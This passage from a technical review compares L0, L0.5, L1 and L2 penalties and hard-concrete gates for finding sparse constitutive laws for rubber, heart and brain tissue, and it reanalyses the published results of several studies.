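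Lin, Foster and Ungar (2011) proved in *A risk ratio comparison of L0 and L1 penalized regression* that, in linear regression, L1 never outperforms L0 by more than a constant factor and is infinitely worse in some cases. This is compatible with the simulations, in which the lasso had a bounded advantage at high noise.

As with L0.5, the low noise of careful material tests favours L0, while their strongly correlated terms favour L1. A formula that explains 95 per cent of the variance in the measured stress implies a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 19, well above the crossing points in the smaller simulations. But the simulations measured only predictions. Hastie and colleagues note that the ranking might differ if the goal were to find the right terms, which is usually the goal of someone who wants a readable formula.

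### Nine procedures on the same materials

*Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection* tests L1 against an approximate L0 search on material laws. Urrea-Quintero, Anton and two co-authors searched with the lasso, orthogonal matching pursuit, and least angle regression (LARS), which starts with no terms and follows the L1 solutions as the limit on the coefficients loosens. They paired each method with three rules for choosing the length of the formula (AIC, BIC and cross-validation), making nine procedures. After selection, every procedure refitted the surviving terms with only a very weak L2 penalty and deleted any coefficient below 0.000001. All coefficients had to be non-negative.

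The first test used artificial data from four known laws with two or four terms, at noise levels of 0, 5 and 10 per cent. The three procedures found exactly the right terms in 102 of 108 cases. Matching pursuit succeeded in all 36 of its cases, the lasso in 34 and LARS in 32. Three of the LARS failures were on noiseless data from a Mooney–Rivlin law, where it kept only one of the two terms. When the material was stretched equally in two directions, the one-term formula was less accurate than a constant stress would have been.

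These success rates probably overstate how well the search methods work. Each library contained only terms from the same family as the true law, which made the task easier. The refit also did much of the selecting. For the four-term law at 10 per cent noise, LARS first chose six terms, and matching pursuit chose eight or nine. The refit then reduced these to the correct four by setting the other coefficients to zero, which it could do because negative coefficients were not allowed. The test therefore shows that the complete procedures work, but it is weaker evidence about whether L0 or L1 selects terms better.

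The second test used measurements of human heart tissue and a library with exponentials. To make the problem linear, the researchers set the numbers inside the exponentials to 1 during the selection and trained them only in the refit. Any value between 0.1 and 10 gave nearly the same selection. All nine procedures produced formulas of four or five terms that explained about 92 per cent of the variance, and most took between 20 and 35 seconds. An earlier four-term formula, from a network that took three to eight hours to train with an L1 penalty, explained 85 per cent. The lasso with BIC selected the same four terms as that network, so its whole improvement came from better coefficients and exponents.

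For rubber, the library had 15 terms and the data came from three kinds of stretching. All the lasso and matching pursuit procedures produced one four-term formula, and all the LARS procedures produced another. The two formulas share only two terms, yet each explains at least 98.8 per cent of the variance in every test. The first fits slightly better, with an average error of 0.063 megapascals compared with 0.067, but the difference is too small to establish that its other two terms describe the rubber and those of the second formula do not.

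## Training an L0 penalty by gradient descent

Searching through subsets works for a short library of named terms but not for a network with a thousand weights. Gradient descent can train such a network in one run, but it needs a penalty with a slope, and the L0 penalty has none because it counts the nonzero coefficients. One solution is to switch each coefficient on and off at random during training and penalise the probability that it is on, which can change smoothly.

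### From a count to an expected count

Write each coefficient as w = v·g. Here v is an ordinary trainable weight, and g is a gate that equals 1 (open) with probability q and 0 (closed) otherwise. Training then minimises

average fitting error over the random gates + α · (q₁ + q₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the expected number of open gates. For a single coefficient with unpenalised value z, the whole expression is

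q(v − z)² + (1 − q)z² + αq

Once v has reached z, the first part is zero and the rest is a straight line in q, from z² when the gate is always closed to α when it is always open. With z = 3 and α = 1, the line falls from 9 to 1, so training opens the gate. With z = 0.5 and the same α, the line rises from 0.25 to 1, so training closes the gate. In general, training opens the gate when |z| > √α and closes it when |z| < √α, which is again hard thresholding with T = √α.

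In a larger model, too, the average over random gates can't be lower than the total for the best single setting of the gates. The lowest possible average is therefore still the L0 minimum, and training reaches it only if the gates settle at 0 or 1.

The remaining problem is to compute the slope. A thousand gates have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so training has to draw settings at random instead of averaging over all of them. But each drawn gate is either 0 or 1, so it gives no slope with respect to q. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) criticizes three existing remedies: one gives very noisy slopes, another gives biased ones, and a third uses smooth gates that never reach exactly zero.

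### The hard-concrete gate

Their alternative, the hard-concrete gate, draws a number that depends smoothly on a trainable parameter θ and then clips it, so that exact zeros and ones are common. (Louizos and colleagues write log α for θ.) Each draw has three steps:

1. Sample a random number u between 0 and 1, and compute s = sigmoid([log u − log(1 − u) + θ]/β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The result lies between 0 and 1.
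2. Stretch the range by computing s(ζ − γ) + γ. With the usual settings, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, this is 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. Clip the result to the interval from 0 to 1. Anything negative becomes exactly 0, and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

With β = 2/3, the usual value, a gate with θ = 0.5 and a weight of v = 3 can give these results:

| Random number u | s | After stretching | Gate g | Coefficient 3g |
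|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1 | 3 |

The probability that the gate is not zero has an exact formula,

sigmoid(θ − β·log(−γ/ζ)) = sigmoid(θ + 1.60)

For θ = 0.5, the probability that the gate is at least partly open is 0.89, so it adds 0.89α to the penalty. The gate is closed in 11 per cent of draws, fully open in 25 per cent and partly open in the rest.

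After training, each gate no longer uses a random number and takes the fixed value 1.2·sigmoid(θ) − 0.1, again clipped to the interval from 0 to 1. For θ = 0.5 this is 0.65, so the final coefficient is 1.94. The fixed gate is exactly 0 if θ is at most −2.40 and exactly 1 if θ is at least 2.40. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) uses the same construction for a matrix of coefficients.

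### Coefficient size, noise and starting values

The penalty depends only on θ. At θ = 0.5 it pushes θ down at a rate of 0.097α, whether the weight behind the gate is 0.1 or 100, so there is no direct penalty on size. An indirect one remains as long as the gate is random, because the average fitting error is

(v · average of g − z)² + v² · variance of g

The second part acts like an L2 penalty. If z = 3 and a simple on-off gate is open 90 per cent of the time, the best v is 3, but the average coefficient is only 2.7. This shrinkage disappears when the gate stops switching between on and off.

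The slopes are noisy because they depend on the random draw. If z is 3, the three draws in the table give fitting errors of 9, 3.8 and 0, although v and θ are the same each time. In the first and last draws, the fitting error has zero slope with respect to θ, because a small change in θ doesn't move a clipped gate. Louizos and colleagues drew only one set of gates for each batch of data. They acknowledged that this can increase the noise, but found that it did not hurt the final network.

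The result also depends on the starting values. In the simple on-off version with z = 3 and α = 1, opening the gate lowers the total only if v is above 0.17. A weight that starts at 0.1 therefore has to grow past 0.17 before its gate closes, and whether it does depends on the step sizes. A closed gate seldom reopens. At θ = −6, a hard-concrete gate is nonzero in about 1 per cent of draws, and the weight behind it trains only in those draws. Gradient descent may therefore fail to find the exact L0 solution, even though it is still the best one.

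### Large networks, 2017 to 2019

Louizos and colleagues gave each unit one gate to make image classifiers smaller and faster. Their network for handwritten digits kept 219 of its 784 inputs, 214 of the 300 units in its first hidden layer and all 100 in its second, with an error of 1.4 per cent. The three competing methods they listed each had an error of 1.8 per cent but kept fewer hidden units.

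*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) tested the gates on two much larger networks, a Transformer for translation and a ResNet-50 for image classification. In more than 4,000 experiments, it compared the gates with magnitude pruning and a third method, removing between 50 and 98 per cent of the weights. Its form of magnitude pruning removed the smallest weights gradually during training and let them return.

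On the translation network, the gates were among the best methods at low and medium sparsity, but magnitude pruning did better at high sparsity and trained 1.24 times as fast. In hundreds of runs with the gates on ResNet-50, the network either kept its accuracy and all its weights, or lost weights and did little better than guessing. Magnitude pruning, with a longer and better-tuned schedule, removed 80 per cent of the weights and reduced accuracy only from 76.69 to 76.52 per cent.

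Gale and colleagues pointed out that a weight that is zero in 10 per cent of training draws, when the gates are random, is not zero after training, when they are fixed. By the formulas above, its gate ends at 0.67, and a gate ends at exactly zero only if it is closed in at least 69 per cent of draws. When they repeated one of the 2017 experiments with a gate on every weight, the network was about as sparse during training as the original but had no zero weights afterwards. They cautioned that settings they hadn't tried might work much better.

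This tested compression rather than interpretability, because a translation network with 90 per cent of its weights removed is still far too large to read. The later work on formulas uses networks with at most a few thousand weights, and the gates have done much better on those.

### Gates in equation learners

The relaxed L0 penalty that beat smoothed L0.5 in Kim and colleagues' success counts used gates of this kind. In *Deep Learning and Symbolic Regression for Discovering Parametric Equations* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the same group then applied it to equations whose form stays fixed while their coefficients vary with a variable t. They trained a copy of the equation learner for each of 128 values of t. Each copy had its own weights, but all shared one set of gates, so each term was present either at every t or at none. A second design replaced the copies with a small network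 that computes the weights from t.

One test function was tx² + 3x for positive t and tx² − 3x for negative t. An ordinary equation learner, which had to express the dependence on t with its own functions, returned more than a dozen terms. At t = −2.619 the network with shared gates gave

−2.621x² − 2.995x − 0.045

where the truth is −2.619x² − 3x. The constant does not belong, and it survived even though Zhang and colleagues deleted every term with a coefficient below 0.01. The gates had not made a cut-off unnecessary.

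They also tested Burgers' equation with a coefficient that varies over time. The network recovered both terms, and at one time point its coefficients of −1.15 and 0.10 matched the true values to two decimals. The network could build the product uuₓ itself, whereas SINDy needed it in its library. SINDy's mean squared error was about 900 times the network's when the library lacked that product and about a hundredth of the network's when the library included it.

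Training was still sensitive to the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues ran 40 trials for each formula and 80 for each differential equation, then kept the best. Some failed runs produced formulas with a redundant term, such as two sine waves of nearly equal frequency instead of one. The extra wave adds a full term to the L0 penalty, so these runs probably stopped at local minima.

Gates can also select input variables before the search for a formula begins. *Noise-Resilient Symbolic Regression with Dynamic Gating Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate on each input to remove irrelevant variables, then uses a second network to search for a formula in the remaining ones. On twelve test formulas with irrelevant variables added, this method did significantly better than several established ones. As written in the paper, however, the gated network is linear. If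 the true formula is x² and x is spread evenly around zero, the best linear fit gives x no weight, so the penalty would remove x even though the formula depends on it.

### From 1,112 parameters to about ten

In *Extreme Sparsification of Physics-Augmented Neural Networks for Interpretable Model Discovery in Mechanics*, Fuhg, Jones and Bouklas (2023) applied the gates to material laws, without using a library of candidate terms. They started from a general-purpose network whose units all compute log(1 + eˣ), and restricted its weights so that the stored energy is a convex function of the deformation measures. They put a gate on every parameter, trained each network ten times from random starts, and reported the run with the median training error.

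The first test used 50 data points from a known law for compressible rubber-like materials. Without a penalty, a network with one hidden layer of 30 units kept 1,112 nonzero parameters. At the weakest of five penalty strengths it kept about 15, with a similar training error. Its average error on 10,000 new points, some of them beyond the training range, was lower than that of the full network. At ten times that strength, the median run gave

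0.398J + 3.095·log[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 · (e^(0.755I₁) + 1)^0.515 · (e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J) + 1)^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

where J is the deformed volume divided by the original volume. The formula fits on a line or two and looks nothing like the true law, but it is short enough to analyse. Fuhg and colleagues could see that the energy stays finite as the material is squeezed to zero volume, which is physically wrong and would have been very hard to spot among 1,112 parameters.

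They then turned to measured data. The counts below leave out the pressure term that keeps the volume constant.

| Material | Numbers in the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber at 20 °C | 9 | R² above 0.99 on a type of test not used in training |
| Human midbrain, first section | 10 | R² of 0.99 in tension and compression, 0.97 in torsion |
| Human midbrain, second section | 10 | R² of 0.99 in tension and compression, 0.96 in torsion |
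| Rail steel | 3 | Close fit up to about 4 per cent strain and beyond |

(R² is the share of the variance that the formula explains. Both midbrain formulas were fitted to the same tests on which they were scored.)

The steel formula is easy to read. It gives the hardening factor, which describes how the elastic limit grows with plastic deformation r, as 0.099 + 1.801/(1 + e^(−194.7r)). The factor starts at 1, rises steeply and levels off at 1.9. The rubber formula contains the neo-Hookean term 0.15I₁ and a logarithm that behaves almost like an exponential over the range of the data. These two terms are close to the pair that Linka and Kuhl's exhaustive search ranked first for rubber, but the formula here also contains I₂.

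The midbrain formulas are a different matter. One of them contains the factor

(1 + 0.0001e^(−0.4491I₁))^194,016

Since (1 + x)ᴺ is close to e^(Nx) when x is tiny, this factor is nearly exp(19.4·e^(−0.449I₁)), a simpler expression that the network's units could not form directly. If 0.0001 is a rounded value, as the four decimals elsewhere in the formula suggest, the 19.4 could be anything from 9.7 to 29. The factor for undeformed tissue could then be anywhere from 12 to 1,900, so a reader could not reproduce the predictions from the printed formula.

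An earlier sparse regression from a library gave a two-term law for the same tissue. Fuhg and colleagues concede that this law might be slightly more interpretable, but it was much less accurate, with R² values of 0.79 and 0.86 for the first section and 0.38 and 0.08 for the second.

An L0 penalty on network parameters counts parameters rather than named terms, so it treats a familiar term and a set of nested logarithms the same if each uses ten parameters. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* raises this objection and instead builds the energy from products of one-variable functions, which can each be plotted separately. It uses L1 and pruning to limit the number of functions. According to *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), research on discovering equations stresses interpretability but seldom makes clear what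 it means.

### Material models of 2025 and 2026

*Physics Augmented Machine Learning Discovery of Composition-Dependent Constitutive Laws* (Yang, Levin and colleagues, 2025) uses the gates as one step in a longer procedure. The researchers printed a soft polymer and four blends of it with a stiff one, and tested three samples of each in tension and torsion at three speeds. They trained one gated network for the whole family, with the mixing ratio as an extra input. The network accurately predicted the behaviour of intermediate blends.

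*Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first uses the gates to reduce a network trained on simple tests, possibly of a related material, to a few parameters. It then adjusts the remaining parameters until a simulation of a sample with a complicated shape matches the deformation that cameras record across the sample's surface. Every adjustment requires solving the full mechanical problem, which is much more manageable with a handful of parameters than with a thousand.

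Singh, Anantha Padmanabha and colleagues (2026) add error bounds in *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification*. They train a sparse formula for the average response, copy its weights into two further networks, and adjust one until it predicts stresses below the noisy measurements and the other until it predicts stresses above them. On artificial data, the bounds enclosed the measurements and also held on the test set. Nikolaos Bouklas co-authored these three studies and the 2023 paper, so most of this evidence for gated material laws comes from one research group and its collaborators.

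## The four penalties compared on brain-tissue data

Few studies try all four penalties on the same networks and measurements. McCulloch and colleagues did so in a 2023 preprint, which the *International Journal for Numerical Methods in Engineering* published in July 2024 as a review article. They trained networks several thousand times to see which terms each penalty keeps and whether repeated runs give the same result.

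### The data and the two networks

The measurements came from earlier tests on 5-millimetre cubes of human grey matter, the brain tissue that contains most of the nerve cell bodies. McCulloch and colleagues used stresses averaged over 15 tension tests, 17 compression tests and 35 shear tests, which gave them three curves with 17 points each. The deformations were small, at most 10 per cent in tension and compression and 0.2 in shear.

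The fitting error uses stresses divided by the largest stress in their test, so that tension, compression and shear count equally. It is the sum of the three tests' average squared differences between predicted and measured stress. An error of 0.06 means the formula typically misses by about 14 per cent of the largest stress, and an error of 0.03 by about 10 per cent.

The first network has the eight terms in I₁ and I₂, including four exponentials, with twelve numbers to train. The second has the eight fixed powers of the stretches and eight numbers to train, all of them coefficients, so its fitting error is convex. The only two-term formula the networks share is the Mooney–Rivlin law, which both can express because the squared stretches of an incompressible material add up to I₁ and their inverse squares add up to I₂.

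### Two terms on synthetic data

McCulloch and colleagues began with this shared law because its two coefficients are easy to plot. They generated stresses from a material with w₁ = w₅ = 1, stretched to twice its length, squeezed to half its length and sheared by up to 0.5. They then added penalties with eight different powers between 0.25 and 8. For each power, they chose α so that the penalty equalled the fitting error at w₁ = w₅ = 2, which makes the powers roughly comparable.

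| Penalty | α | Where the minima lie (w₁, w₅) | Total there |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 3.94 | (1.57, 0) and (0, 1.74) | 5.56 and 5.96 |
| L1 | 2.79 | (1.07, 0.39) | 4.82 |
| L2 | 1.39 | (0.84, 0.76) | 2.22 |

The lowest total in each row is the one that McCulloch and colleagues report, and the positions follow from their settings. (Their values of α fit an error summed over the eleven points of each test. For an averaged error, they would be eleven times smaller.)

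Every power below 1 produces two minima besides the trap at zero, one on each axis, where only one term remains. A training run that starts near the wrong axis stays there, and under L0.5 its final total is about 7 per cent higher. Every power above 1 produces a single minimum, where both terms stay in the formula.

McCulloch and colleagues group L1 with the powers below 1 and describe it as setting w₅ to zero in this example. But their total of 4.82 is below 4.89, the lowest total possible with w₅ = 0, so w₅ can't be zero. L1 shrinks the second term at this strength and removes it only when α reaches about 4.6. L1 also has a single minimum here, so training can't get stuck on the wrong axis.

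The material in this example has two terms, so deleting one of them is a mistake. In the L0.5 solutions, the remaining coefficient rises well above its true value of 1 to make up for the missing term. The example shows how many minima each penalty creates, but it can't show which penalty finds the right formula.

McCulloch and colleagues repeated the exercise with the brain data, where the best unpenalised fit had already dropped the first term and had w₅ = 0.84. This time they used the same strength, α = 0.66, for all powers. This makes the comparison fairly even, because a coefficient of 1 adds the same penalty under every power. The coefficient w₅ fell to 0.59 under L0.5 and to 0.49 with a power of 0.75. With a power of 0.25, both terms disappeared, leaving a formula that predicts zero stress. The researchers treat these results as a warning against overly strong penalties.

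### A hundred runs for each setting

For the full networks, they used penalty powers of 0.5, 1 and 2 and strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They trained each network 100 times at each of the twelve settings, with different starting weights and the Adam optimiser, for a total of 2,400 runs. A quarter of these runs had no penalty, because a strength of 0 removes the penalty whatever the power.

Without a penalty, the network with exponentials typically kept four terms, all built from I₂. In one series of L1 runs, the number of terms fell from four at α = 0 to three at α = 0.01 and one at α = 0.1.

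At the highest strength, all L0.5 and L1 runs except a few outliers ended with a single term. Some kept the linear term, I₂ − 3, and others kept its exponential. L2 consistently removed the linear I₁ term and its exponential, and kept the other six.

McCulloch and colleagues also trained this network ten times at each of ten penalty strengths between 0 and 0.1. L0.5 shortened the formula at lower strengths than L1 did. Both eventually reduced it to one term, while L2 levelled off at six.

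Without a penalty, the network of fixed powers kept all eight terms. As α increased, L0.5 and L1 gradually removed terms until the term with the power −8 dominated. In the L1 run shown in the paper, its coefficient was 0.053 kilopascals. L2 also favoured this term but kept all eight. The runs found similar terms across the three penalties and the 100 starting points.

The power −8 is the most negative in the network, which suggests the best power lies outside the library. Earlier studies of the same kind of tissue found one-term laws with powers of −18 and −19. The runs therefore selected the same term, the best one available, and none of the penalties could show that a better one was missing.

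### Every formula with one or two terms

For L0, McCulloch and colleagues did not train the whole network with a penalty. They fitted all eight one-term formulas and all 28 two-term formulas of the network with exponentials, each without any shrinkage. The one-term formulas had these errors:

| Form of the term | From I₁ | From I₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.092 | 0.071 |
| Exponential of the linear part | 0.089 | 0.069 |
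| Square | 0.086 | 0.059 |
| Exponential of the square | 0.086 | 0.060 |

Every I₂ term fits better than every I₁ term. The neo-Hookean law, which is the linear I₁ term and one of the most widely used models for soft materials, fits worst. The best single term is the quadratic I₂ term, 19.6(I₂ − 3)², with an error of 0.0594.

The best pair combines the two I₂ exponentials and has an error of 0.0328:

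0.484[exp(0.839(I₂ − 3)) − 1] + 3.208[exp(3.427(I₂ − 3)²) − 1]

With the L0 penalty added, the totals are 0.0594 + α for the best single term and 0.0328 + 2α for the best pair. These are equal at α = 0.0266, so L0 selects the pair below that strength and the single term above it. A formula with no terms has an error of about 0.67, so L0 keeps one term until α reaches about 0.61. The study doesn't give the best error for three terms, so a longer formula may beat the pair at some lower strength.

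These errors also show that L0.5 and L1 did not end with the best single term. The two terms they alternated between rank third and fourth, behind the square and its exponential. Both penalties are much larger for a coefficient of 19.6 than for the 0.84 that the linear term needs. This is the selection bias that McCulloch and colleagues criticize in L1.

The loss of accuracy was small. The typical error is about 15 per cent of the largest stress for the terms that L0.5 and L1 kept, once refitted, compared with 14 per cent for the square. The square also has a physical defect. Its shear stress, 4 × 19.6 × γ³, has zero slope at γ = 0, so undeformed tissue would have no shear stiffness. *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection Criteria* treats a positive shear stiffness at rest as a condition for a physically consistent law. Unlike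 the square, the linear term meets this condition, so the "biased" choice is arguably the more sensible one-term law. The best pair of terms also meets it and fits much better than either single term.

### Different names for nearly the same curve

The deformations in the brain tests are so small that I₂ − 3 never exceeds 0.04. For such small numbers, exp(x) − 1 is almost equal to x, so each exponential term nearly coincides with its plain version. Multiplying out the numbers in the best pair turns it into approximately

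0.41(I₂ − 3) + 11(I₂ − 3)²

The pair of plain terms, fitted directly, has coefficients of 0.406 and 11.2. Using either version of each term gives four possible pairs, all with errors that round to 0.033. On these data, the eight-term network therefore has only about four distinct terms, and the four-term formula it found without a penalty is roughly equivalent to a two-term formula.

One run returned a linear law and another an exponential one. The two laws suggest different mechanisms, but their curves are close over the measured range, so either can be used there with little loss of accuracy. The choice matters for larger deformations and for a physical explanation of the stiffening, and these data can hardly settle which law is right.

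### Minima from the model and minima from the penalty

Because one network has a convex fitting error and the other doesn't, the repeated runs help to separate two causes of local minima.

| Penalty | Fixed powers (convex error) | Exponentials (non-convex error) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Runs ended with similar terms | Runs alternated between two terms |
| L0.5 | Mostly the power −8, with some alternation | Runs alternated between two terms |

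With fixed powers, the fitting error and the L1 penalty are both convex, so the objective has no poor local minima. On the network with exponentials, L1 gave two different answers. The exponentials must be involved, since the L1 penalty is convex in both cases. But this result doesn't prove that the fitting error had separate minima before the penalty was added, because adding L1 to a non-convex error can create new minima.

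L0.5 with fixed powers is the opposite case, in which only the penalty can produce local minima. McCulloch and colleagues describe this network's results as consistent and explain them by a single global minimum. In their conclusions, however, they cite the same L0.5 runs as a sign of multiple minima, because the runs alternated between two neighbouring terms, the powers −6 and −8. The fitting error alone has a single minimum, but adding L0.5 can create a separate local minimum for each of two similar terms, and a run can get stuck in either.

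For L0.5 on the network with exponentials, both causes are present, and the runs don't show how much each contributes. L1 alternated between the same two terms, which suggests that the exponentials are at least partly responsible.

McCulloch and colleagues plotted the fitting error for all 28 pairs of terms in the network with exponentials, and every plot was convex. They fixed the numbers inside the exponentials at 0.25 and varied only the two coefficients in front, so the stress was linear in those coefficients and the plots had to be convex. The plots therefore don't rule out the local minima, which can appear only when the numbers inside the exponentials are trained as well.

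### The recommendations

McCulloch and colleagues advise scaling the data and the coefficients before using any penalty. Their advice on the penalties themselves is:

- L0: Start every project by fitting all one-term and two-term formulas. Then add further terms one by one, and use the fitted coefficients as starting values for larger networks.
- L0.5: Train from several different starting points, including the coefficients from the one-term fits, or raise α gradually from zero. Then compare the remaining error with that of the best small formulas.
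- L1: Always check the result against the best one-term and two-term formulas, because the strengths that remove terms often change which terms survive.
- L2: Don't use it, or any other power above 1, to shorten a formula.

They call L0 the "most honest" of the penalties because α directly sets the penalty for each term and does not penalize the size of the coefficients. They also warn that the best formula of one size may not contain the best formula of the next smaller size. In their table, for example, the best single term is the square, but the best pair contains the exponential of the square instead. Starting from the square and adding a linear term would give an error of 0.033, so adding terms one at a time loses almost nothing on these data.

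The advice to begin with small formulas is the best supported of the four, and following it takes little computation even for larger libraries. A heart-tissue network with 32 terms has 32 one-term formulas and 496 two-term formulas, so trying them all takes only 528 short fits. With eight terms, trying every formula of up to four terms takes 162 fits.

### How much the comparison can show

The case against L2 doesn't depend much on this experiment, because the mathematics predicts the same result. The ranking of the other three penalties is less certain.

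McCulloch and colleagues carefully adjusted α for the synthetic example, but in the full networks they compared the powers at the same values of α. For a single coefficient on a standard scale, α = 0.1 removes values up to 0.05 under L1 and up to 0.20 under L0.5. L0.5 should therefore give a shorter formula at that setting, even if it is no better at choosing terms. Because α has different units under each penalty, their conclusion that L1 needs a larger α also depends on measuring the coefficients in kilopascals. In pascals, L1 would usually need the smaller α.

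The L0 results also came from complete searches with unpenalised coefficients, whereas the L0.5 and L1 results came from single training runs without refitting. Refitting would have removed the shrinkage bias from the L0.5 and L1 formulas, but not the selection bias. A fairer test would compare refitted formulas of the same length, for both single terms and pairs.

The study also trained on all the data and kept none for testing. McCulloch and colleagues say that powers above 1 improve predictions, but they measured only how well each formula fits its training data. They had split the data in earlier work, and they list the missing split among this study's limitations, along with the small networks and the lack of tests with controlled noise.

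Almost all the evidence here comes from three averaged curves for one kind of tissue. Averaging removes much of the variation between samples, so the 51 points look cleaner than data from any single brain specimen would. The runs varied the starting weights but not the data, so they show how reliably training finds a minimum, but not whether another set of specimens would lead to the same terms.

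### Later studies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used all of these penalties except L2 to select terms in material laws, but the studies discussed below don't repeat the full comparison on other tissues. Tan and colleagues agree that L2 does not produce sparsity and use a relaxed L0 penalty. Singh and colleagues also use a relaxed L0 penalty, and object that L1 penalises the size of the parameters rather than their number.

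*Discovering uncertainty* (2025) uses L0.5 in a network whose coefficients are probability distributions instead of single numbers. If the coefficients can be correlated, eight terms require 52 parameters instead of 16, which makes short formulas even more important. The penalty acts on the average of each coefficient, weighted by how much its term contributes to the stress. When a coefficient's average reaches zero, its spread does too, which removes the term from the model.

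L1 is still common. *Atrial constitutive neural networks* (2025) applied it to tissue from the upper chambers of one patient's heart. A strength of 1 gave the preferred balance between accuracy and length among the values tested (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). This fits McCulloch and colleagues' remark that L1 often needs strengths of about 1. The network could form 65,535 formulas, yet it found very similar four-term laws for the left and right sides. This is encouraging for L1, though two samples from one patient are a small test. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* also uses L1, but adds separate penalties for terms that couple two or three deformation measures. Terms that couple three measures are often difficult to interpret, while those with one or two are easier to relate to established material laws.

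The experiments differ most clearly in how much damage L1 does. In the nine-procedure comparison, the lasso and matching pursuit selected the same formula for rubber. That comparison put all terms on the same scale before applying the penalty and refitted the remaining terms afterwards. The 100-run experiments on brain tissue did neither, which probably explains part of the difference. The rubber data also support the warning about formulas of different sizes. Both LARS and matching pursuit first picked (I₁ − 3)², but neither final formula contains it.

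*Discovery of Hyperelastic Constitutive Laws from Experimental Data with EUCLID* (2025) also uses L1 and then refits the selected terms without a penalty.

Knowing the true law makes it easier to judge how often L1 removes the wrong terms. In *Non-smooth optimization meets automated material model discovery*, Flaschel, Hastie and Kuhl (2025) tested L1 followed by refitting on artificial data generated from four standard laws. Their model was a linear combination of 14 candidate terms, each a product of powers of I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3. Kuhl also co-authored the brain-tissue study.

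| True law | Terms | Result without noise | Result with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Hookean | 1 | Correct terms | Correct terms |
| Mooney–Rivlin | 2 | Correct terms | Correct terms |
| Yeoh | 3 | Correct terms | Two of the three terms |
| Biderman | 4 | Three terms, one of them false | Three terms, one of them false |

The objective is convex, so a local minimum can't explain the failure on the noise-free Biderman data. Flaschel and colleagues offer two explanations. Several formulas in the library may produce almost the same stresses, and L1 only approximates counting terms. The result also depends on the penalty strength α. Without noise, the L1 solution approaches the true law as α falls to zero, but for the three-term Yeoh law the exact formula appeared only when α was practically zero.

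They then added a term with a trainable power of the stretches, which makes the fitting error non-convex. When training started with every parameter at 1, L1 recovered a law consisting of one such term. But it replaced the first Mooney–Rivlin term with a power of 2.48, even though that term, a power of exactly 2, was already in the library. It also reduced a three-term mixture to a single power term. When they started from zero with a strong penalty and weakened it step by step, L1 recovered the Mooney–Rivlin terms but not the power term in both laws that contained it. As in the brain-tissue network with exponentials, the formula L1 returned depended on the starting parameter values.

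## How scaling and factored weights change what a penalty does

In the brain-tissue experiments, L1 and L0.5 passed over the best single term, and the published one-term fits are enough to calculate why. According to McCulloch and colleagues, the square, 19.6(I₂ − 3)², has an error of 0.059, and the linear term, 0.84(I₂ − 3), has an error of 0.071. Adding each penalty at α = 0.1, without letting the coefficients shrink, gives these totals:

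| Penalty | Square, w = 19.6 | Linear, w = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.02 | 0.155 |
| L0.5 | 0.50 | 0.163 |
| L0 | 0.159 | 0.171 |

Only L0 keeps the term that fits better. The L1 penalty on the square is 1.96, more than 30 times its fitting error.

The square is still at a disadvantage when the coefficients are allowed to shrink. The error with no terms is about 0.67, which implies that L1 deletes the square from a one-term formula once α exceeds 0.06. L1 keeps the linear term until α is about 1.4. L1 selects the square over the linear term only when α is below about 0.0006, and L0.5 does so only when α is below about 0.003. Penalties that weak leave several terms in the network anyway.

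The square's coefficient is large only because (I₂ − 3)² never exceeds 0.0016 in these tests, not because of any property of the tissue. Measuring the deformation in hundredths, with x = 100(I₂ − 3), changes the two laws to 0.00196x² and 0.0084x. They predict the same stresses as before, but the L1 totals at α = 0.1 are now 0.060 for the square and 0.072 for the linear term, so L1 selects the square. L0.5 also switches to the square. The L0 totals stay at 0.159 and 0.171.

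### Putting the terms on one scale

As with a cut-off, the usual remedy is to rescale the candidate functions first. If each function is divided by the root mean square of the stress it produces, the square of a term's best coefficient equals the error that the term removes on its own. In the brain-tissue example, the squared term removes about 0.61 and the linear term about 0.60, so their standardised coefficients are 0.78 and 0.77. At α = 0.1, the L1 total is about 0.138 for the squared term and 0.149 for the linear term, so L1 selects the squared term, which also fits better.

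Statisticians usually also subtract each variable's average. In a material law, however, shifting the inputs may leave undeformed material with stored energy or stress, as Alheit and colleagues point out. They therefore only divide each power of each deformation measure by its largest value in the data. For the brain-tissue terms, this would change the coefficients from 19.6 and 0.84 to 0.031 and 0.034.

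McCulloch and colleagues suggest a different yardstick, which is to divide each coefficient in the penalty by the value it takes when its term is fitted alone. The penalty becomes

α · (|w₁/w₁*|^p + … + |w₈/w₈*|^p)

where the starred values come from the one-term fits. A term at its one-term value then adds exactly α, whatever the power p. For single terms that have not shrunk, L1 and L0.5 therefore give the same totals as L0.

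The normalised penalties still differ on longer formulas. The linear term and the square together have an error of 0.033, with coefficients of 0.406 and 11.2, or 48 and 57 per cent of their one-term values. At α = 0.1, the normalised L1 penalty on the pair is only 0.105, hardly more than for one term, so the pair's total is 0.138, lower than the square's 0.159. The pair's total is 0.178 under L0.5 and 0.233 under L0, so the square alone has the lower total under both. Normalising removes the effect of units, but it doesn't make the L1 penalty a count of terms.

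McCulloch and colleagues tried the normalised penalty on the eight-term network, with ten runs at each of ten strengths. The normalised penalty removed terms at lower strengths than the ordinary penalty did. At high strengths, the two penalties gave a similar fit and number of terms.

### Moving size into another layer

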